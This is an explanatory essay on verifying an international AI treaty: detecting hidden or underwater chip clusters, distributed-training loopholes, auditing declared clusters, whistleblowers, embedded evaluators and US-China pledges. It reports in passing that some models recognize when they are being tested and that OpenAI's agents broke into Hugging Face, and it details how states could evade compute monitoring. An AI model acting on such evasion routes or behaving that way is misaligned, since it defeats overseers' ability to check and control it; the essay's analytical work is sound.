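Newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to hold the equivalent of 904,000 H100s on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, or about 2,290 per megawatt, up from 840 now. That is growth of about 1.65 times a year, close to the 1.6 that Scher and Thiergart give for AI chips in general.

Training methods have been improving even faster. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. If both trends continued, the power needed for a job that now takes 100,000 H100s and 130 megawatts would fall by a factor of 1.6 × 3, or 4.8, each year:

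After one year: 130 ÷ 4.8 = 27 megawatts

After two years: 27 ÷ 4.8 = 5.6 megawatts

By a rough projection from trends that Scher and Thiergart reported in 2024, in two years the job would fit in a building too small for satellites to pick out reliably. This assumes that the cheater can get the newest chips, which tracking new production is meant to prevent. A hidden stock of old H100s would benefit only from better methods. On the same estimate, its power needs would take three years to fall below 10 megawatts, going from 130 to 43, then 14, then just under 5. This is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research on training methods as well as the number of chips.

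How much this matters depends on the treaty's goal. If governments only want to stop a rival from having the best AI, small sites matter less, because whoever has the most compute can use the same improved methods on a larger scale. If they want to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger, they have to check more sites every year, because improved methods let smaller sites reach that level.

Koopmanschap and Barten reached the second conclusion. They divided enforcement into preventing misuse of chips at monitored sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They compared eight published proposals, which gave most of their detail on monitored sites. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the size limit falls, because the other two jobs involve chips that somebody already knows about.

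They think sites with at least about 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, but that outsiders cannot rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 if a state is hiding it. They add that the 10,000 figure comes from a single open study, that intelligence agencies may do better, and that researchers have barely examined deliberate concealment. Their most hopeful point is that the search has to succeed only once, because if inspectors track every new chip from the day a treaty starts, the only chips left to find are those already hidden by then.

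### Data centers under the sea

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a state could hide its chips from satellites by putting them on the seabed. They reviewed the underwater data centers that companies have built, worked out what a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need, and estimated what different sensors could detect. They estimated that the cluster would need about 150 megawatts of power, a little above Scher and Thiergart's figure.

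Underwater data centers have been tried on a small scale. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed steel cylinder off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1 percent failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but the company ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander now operates commercial capsules off Hainan. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need more than 600 times the 240 kilowatts that Microsoft's cylinder drew.

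Teague and colleagues found that engineers could supply power to a data center on the seabed and that the sea would cool it. Maintenance was the main obstacle. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If stoppages rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Software could fix many of these failures, but some would need a technician to reseat a connector or clean an optical fiber, which nobody could do inside a sealed capsule.

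They judged the sensors as follows:

- **Heat:** Thermal imaging would probably miss a working cluster except in shallow, calm water, because the sea spreads the warmth before it reaches the surface.
- **Sound:** Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometers away, but ships, wind farms and pumping stations make similar sounds.
- **Satellite pictures:** Satellites cannot see a submerged capsule, but they can watch the work of building, installing and servicing it. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle heavy power cables.

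Teague and colleagues concluded that an underwater cluster was technically possible but a comparatively unlikely way to cheat. They expected a state to prefer an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building, where technicians could reach the machines. Their calculations are order-of-magnitude estimates, and many specifications of existing capsules come from companies' own claims. They made no comparable calculation for land sites, so their study is more informative about the sea than about how well a state could hide a cluster on land.

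### MIRI's answer to the charge of cheating

MIRI's November 2025 post *Preventing covert ASI development in countries within our agreement* ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence) responded to a common objection to the MIRI draft, that countries would sign it and run secret projects anyway. The post expected inspectors to find the vast majority of existing chips and nearly all new ones, and guessed that they would miss the equivalent of 10,000 to 500,000 H100s. That number would shrink, since hidden chips wear out and their owners could not easily replace them. Leaders who believed that superintelligence would probably kill everyone would insist on intrusive inspections and, if necessary, destroy the equipment of anyone who refused them.

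The author thought there would probably be too few hidden chips to be a major concern. But by MIRI's own figures, 10,000 H100s in one cluster could pass the treaty's ceiling in a little over a day. In a year at full speed they could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly 80 times what training DeepSeek-R1 took. The argument that governments wouldn't cheat therefore depends heavily on their leaders being too frightened to try. A government that thought its own scientists could control the danger would have less reason to comply. The Soviet program went ahead even though plague and smallpox could have spread back to Soviet cities.

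In April 2026 MIRI closed a gap in its draft. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that someone could have gathered thousands of chips in small groups, each under the 16-chip limit, and used them together to train one model. The draft already banned this, but inspectors who found one small group would have had trouble proving that it was part of a larger operation. A MIRI researcher reviewed published experiments on this kind of training and built a simulator to estimate how well it would work at larger scales. MIRI then added a second limit, which caps the total memory of the chips in a group at that of 16 H100s.

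According to MIRI, the new limit nearly doubles the cost of such an operation and requires five times as many separate sites. These figures are provisional because the full report was still unpublished in April and the simulator extrapolates to scales that nobody has tried. The number of people involved may be a better safeguard than the cost. MIRI expects such an operation to need tens of thousands of sites, each set up and maintained by visiting technicians, any of whom could report it.

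## Could forbidden AI work be hidden inside known laboratories?

Biopreparat mostly hid the purpose of its work, not its buildings. A company or government that broke a limit on AI could do the same by declaring a data center and running forbidden work there alongside permitted work. Satellites and chip counts might find a hidden site, but they would not reveal forbidden work at a declared one. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips had been used for, or hear it from somebody who worked there.

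### Checking what a known cluster did

If an AI developer saves its code, its data and copies of a model at several stages of training, inspectors can rerun part of the training and see whether they get the same result. They cannot check a vaccine factory this way, because making a new batch would not prove what its fermenters produced last month.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, divides verification into two steps. Inspectors first check that the owner's account of the cluster's work is true, for example by rerunning samples. They then check that the account is complete by estimating the cluster's total computing from power meters or other sensors and subtracting the declared work. UN inspectors in Iraq used the same reasoning when they compared imports of growth medium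 with the amount hospitals could have used.

If the limit is low, these sums have to be very exact. The ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty is an example. A thousand H100s would reach it in 12 days, which is 12,000 chip-days of work. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can do 3 million chip-days of work in a 30-day month:

12,000 ÷ 3,000,000 = 0.4 percent

If inspectors could account for the cluster's work only to within 1 percent, the owner could hide two forbidden training runs within that margin of error every month. Baker and colleagues were considering larger violations, involving thousands of chips for several months, which would be much harder to hide this way. An owner could also claim that the missing chip-days were idle time. To check that claim, inspectors would need to know how busy a cluster should be when it runs a given job, which the paper lists as an open research problem.

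Baker and colleagues suggest three technical sources of evidence. Security features inside each chip could log what it does, taps on the network could copy the data that chips exchange, and sensors could measure physical signs such as power use. The chips' logs would be the most complete, but the inspecting country would have to trust hardware that a rival might have tampered with. Engineers could add some kinds of taps and sensors to machines already in use.

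Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around all three methods until engineers make substantial progress. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that governments could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. Their plan involves simple checking devices in each data center and a shared facility, trusted by both sides, that would analyze the evidence without revealing anyone's code. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers will learn to train large models across many small sites, but their forecast is still an informed guess about equipment that mostly does not exist yet. The two reports are not fully independent, since Miles Brundage contributed to both.

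Inspectors who can see this much will also learn things that have nothing to do with the treaty. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that records showing whether a training run stayed under a limit could also show how quickly a country can mobilize its chips and which sites do national security work. Daley expects a loop in which a government that fears spying restricts the data, the restrictions leave more doubt, and the other government asks for more access. American resistance to BWC inspections grew in a similar way after the Russian visits to Pfizer. Daley wants systems that report whether a site complied and as little else as possible, with a way for the inspected side to check what data left the site. He calls it conjecture that this could work against a hostile state.

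### Research on a handful of chips

Large training runs need industrial installations, but the research that makes training more efficient often doesn't. The MIRI draft restricts such research too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), by the draft's lead author, considers how to enforce that restriction. It cites a 2025 study of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. That is half the number of chips an owner could keep unmonitored under the draft, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

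This is much closer to biology than to missiles. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to be sure of a method eventually need a bigger cluster, which is easier to notice. Nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of computing power slows research at the leading companies, so it is hard to say how far a small secret group could get.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance. Five of them are not verification in the usual sense, though he thinks they would still give other countries more confidence.

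| What the mechanisms cover | Number | Examples | Readiness and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants, spying, sting operations | Mostly familiar methods, but they depend on a suspicion or on somebody talking |
| Declared organizations | 12 | AI that reviews code, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans, signed statements by staff | Statements are cheap but weak against a skilled cheater; reviewers must be sure they see all the code |
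| Declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training runs for unfamiliar methods, screening the work that AI models do | Most need further research, and they cover only chips that inspectors monitor |
| Spread of models and knowledge | 3 | Keeping AI that can do AI research out of the wrong hands | They delay a cheater without detecting one |

Reviewing training runs is one of the more promising ideas because it would catch cheaters when they tried to use their results. A team that made a discovery on a few hidden chips would want to apply it on a large cluster, where inspectors would be watching. If the inspectors found a method that was unknown when the agreement began, they would have evidence of forbidden research somewhere.

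Inspectors could also test the models. If nobody may use more computing or better methods, models should stop improving, so a sudden jump in ability would need an explanation. This works only for models the developer hands over. Scher adds that researchers cannot yet reliably predict a model's ability from what went into it, and that some models now recognize when they are being tested. He therefore treats a surprising score as a reason to investigate rather than as proof.

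Other proposals in the catalog resemble Biopreparat's security arrangements. Scher describes software that records what researchers do on their work computers, and secure offices where they may not bring personal devices. He warns that governments could misuse such tools for political repression. In a country whose government was itself cheating, the same controls would also help stop researchers from contacting inspectors.

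### The people who would know

Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence as further sources of evidence, and consider them the most readily available. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the best ways to find secret projects, and the Soviet case supports him.

Scher suggests anonymous reporting channels, asylum that covers a whistleblower's family, and rewards. Asylum for families would have mattered to Pasechnik, who left his family behind when he defected. Scher models the rewards on those of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The commission can fine companies, but an international body could rarely collect a fine from a powerful state, so rewards for scientists from secret government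 laboratories would need another source of money.

Interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors question a site's staff. An interview was useful at Koltsovo in 1991, when a technician admitted to smallpox research that his superiors then denied. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent abuse. In the Soviet Union that would probably have put a KGB officer in the room, and the technician might have said nothing.

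How much protection insiders offer also depends on how many of them know the secret. Suppose that each person who knows about a forbidden project has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in any year, and that they decide independently. Both assumptions are invented. The chance that at least one of them reveals it within a year is:

300 people: 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95 percent

30 people: 1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26 percent

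5 people: 1 − 0.99⁵ = 5 percent

About 30 people held the clearance for offensive work at Koltsovo. The KGB probably kept each person's yearly chance of leaking well below 1 percent. At 0.1 percent, there would be only a 26 percent chance of a leak in a year even with 300 people. The smallest projects matter most for the future, because Scher expects AI systems to do much of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A project that needs only five people has very few potential witnesses. He notes that inspectors could partly make up for this by monitoring AI systems more closely than they could decently monitor people.

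For now, most staff at AI companies can travel, change employers and criticize their company in public, which almost nobody in Biopreparat could do. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the most powerful AI, few enough for investigators to know who they are. An AI agreement would also be famous, so AI staff could not plead ignorance of it, as Biopreparat's scientists did of the BWC.

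A government project could remove some of these differences. It could require security clearances, restrict travel and tell its staff a version of Biopreparat's closed legend. Testing whether an AI model can write dangerous software looks much like making it better at doing so, so managers could plausibly describe forbidden work as defense. They could also claim, as the KGB did, that the other side was cheating. An engineer who believed both stories would know about the project but not consider it a violation.

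Conscience might still work differently among people who work on AI. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, former CIA officer Mulligan (2026) advises recruiters that many potential sources have mixed feelings about their work on AI, and that some regard competition between countries as trivial beside the danger to humanity. His claim is plausible but not well documented, because he is giving advice to spies and doesn't say how many such people there are.

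Mulligan also expects AI to make informants harder to trust. A fabricator could use a language model to invent consistent reports, with false documents and photographs. Curveball, the Iraqi defector, fabricated his reports without such help. Cameras and facial recognition software would make it harder for an officer to meet a real source unobserved. Mulligan concludes that agencies will need human sources more, because agencies can test a person's reliability over years. Inspectors who could check an informant's story on the ground would be equally useful.

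Companies can also discourage their staff from talking. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC story, two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside safety evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this. The facts are unsettled, but employees who believe Balesni may keep quiet whether or not he is right.

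### Promises that need checking

The dismissals came while AI companies were promising to admit outsiders. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of advanced AI and pledged to let independent evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

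Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. The team has six members, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR may publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can black out passages only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far.

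Those are stronger terms than the trilateral visitors had, and the evaluators can stay much longer. But they cannot see customer data, legal advice or the models' architecture (their basic design). Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. A limit on AI research would partly concern new designs, so evaluators working under these rules could not fully check whether a lab was complying.

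OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the access Altman promised. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavorable.

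Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Under such terms, a visitor to Koltsovo could not have published the technician's remark about smallpox without other proof.

The evaluators also aren't looking for secret projects. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models come too late, because failures such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face arise earlier in development. Apollo will therefore check claims about matters such as whether training encouraged models to work against their developers. These checks would not reveal a training run that nobody had mentioned. Apollo itself warned in *Principles for Embedded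 Evaluations* (2026) that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or companies ignore what they find.

Evaluators may also lack independence. Anthropic uses the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators and will pay it directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with other large commercial ties to a company should evaluate it.

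The US and Chinese governments have promised less. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

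Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said at the summit that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, and officials still had to work out the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Bessent said afterward that the two presidents had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

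| Promise | What outsiders can check | What they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic admits evaluators | METR's reports, and its complaints about cuts | Matters in the excluded categories, and projects nobody mentions to METR |
| OpenAI admits evaluators | Published reports, and refusals to confirm what staff said | What staff said, unless OpenAI confirms it or other proof exists |
| Companies develop AI more slowly | Release dates | The computing used in training, which companies treat as commercially sensitive |
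| Companies hire auditors under the White House accord | Whether a company names one | How much the auditor saw, unless the auditor may say so |
| The United States and China report serious AI incidents | Whether the channel exists and carries messages | Incidents that a government chooses not to report |
| Humans take part in military decisions | Almost nothing | Whether a weapon's software waits for a person |

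Harack and colleagues rate the last kind of rule as very hard to verify today, and think it would still be hard after five years of work, because no army wants a rival to examine its weapons. Neither government has promised to limit how much computing it uses or which models it trains, so a large secret training project in either country would not yet break any promise to the other.

### What a delay would cost

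If governments agreed on AI limits, they would have much less time to catch a violation than they had with the BWC. Even if Pasechnik's defection counts as proof, detecting the Soviet violation took 14 years and seven months from the treaty's entry into force.

AI changes faster. Researchers measure progress partly by the length of task that a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, estimated that this length doubles about every four months. A lag of one year would allow three doublings:

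2 × 2 × 2 = 8

A project that started with a model able to do an hour's work could end up with one able to do a full working day's work. If everyone else had kept to the agreement, the cheater would be ahead by that whole increase.

| Delay | Where a delay of that length occurred | Doublings | Increase in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | From the protest of May 1990 to the first visits to Soviet institutes | 2 | 4 times |
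| 1 year | | 3 | 8 times |
| 4 years | From UNSCOM's start in Iraq to Iraq's admission of production | 12 | About 4,000 times |
| 14 years 7 months | From the BWC's entry into force to Pasechnik's defection | About 44 | Too large to mean anything |

The lower rows are not forecasts, since a trend of this kind is unlikely to continue for 14 years. The figures also describe the best models from companies with enormous resources. A hidden project with a few thousand chips would probably progress more slowly, especially if it could no longer use published research. But it might start with a stolen copy of a leading model.

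The first row is the most worrying, because Britain and the United States already had their evidence when those eight months began. If an AI agreement left the terms of access to be settled after a violation, two doublings could pass before anyone gained access, even with perfect detection. Daley therefore wants governments to agree beforehand on a quick way to challenge suspected violations and on escalating penalties. He also wants checks during training, because once a developer has finished and copied a forbidden model, he writes, detection provides "information, not a warning".

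### Is biology the right comparison?

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five sets of security agreements. It concludes that inspections were vital to the nuclear and chemical agreements, while the BWC relied too much on what governments reported about themselves. It recommends that an AI agreement include strong verification from the beginning. AI companies could easily repeat the American objection that inspections would expose trade secrets.

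The International Atomic Energy Agency already had powers to inspect nuclear sites, but an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret program in 2002. Inspectors then went in and found violations. As in the Soviet case, outsiders learned of the secret from informants, but in Iran an institution could act on the information more quickly. This suggests that an AI treaty would need both informants and inspectors, since neither was enough alone in Iran.

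Harack and colleagues give reasons to be more hopeful about verifying AI work. They argue that, contrary to the common view, digital activity is not harder to verify than physical activity, because cryptography already lets computers across the internet check one another's identities and messages. AI also depends on chips that inspectors can count. This argument is persuasive for large training runs but much weaker for research on eight chips, where the Soviet comparison fits well.

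Daley places AI between missiles and biology because a large cluster is as conspicuous as a missile base but, like a fermenter, has many uses. It can serve businesses, scientists and spies at once. He thinks AI policy can borrow methods from arms control, but doubts that arms control is a good guide to countries' motives. Some nuclear treaties worked because each side accepted that it could not escape the other's weapons. A country that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has less reason to accept limits and more reason to cheat.

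Biopreparat offers little guidance on how useful a hidden AI program would be to its owner. Secrecy made the Soviet weapons useless as a deterrent, but a government with a secret lead in AI could use its AI for research, hacking or military planning while denying that it existed. A hidden AI program might therefore benefit its owner more than Biopreparat did.

In 1963, governments also settled for an arms control agreement limited to what they could check. Early that year, Nikita Khrushchev offered three annual inspections to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and Daley treats both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt each government could accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which both countries continued for more than 25 years. An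 AI agreement could similarly cover large training runs and leave out small-scale research.
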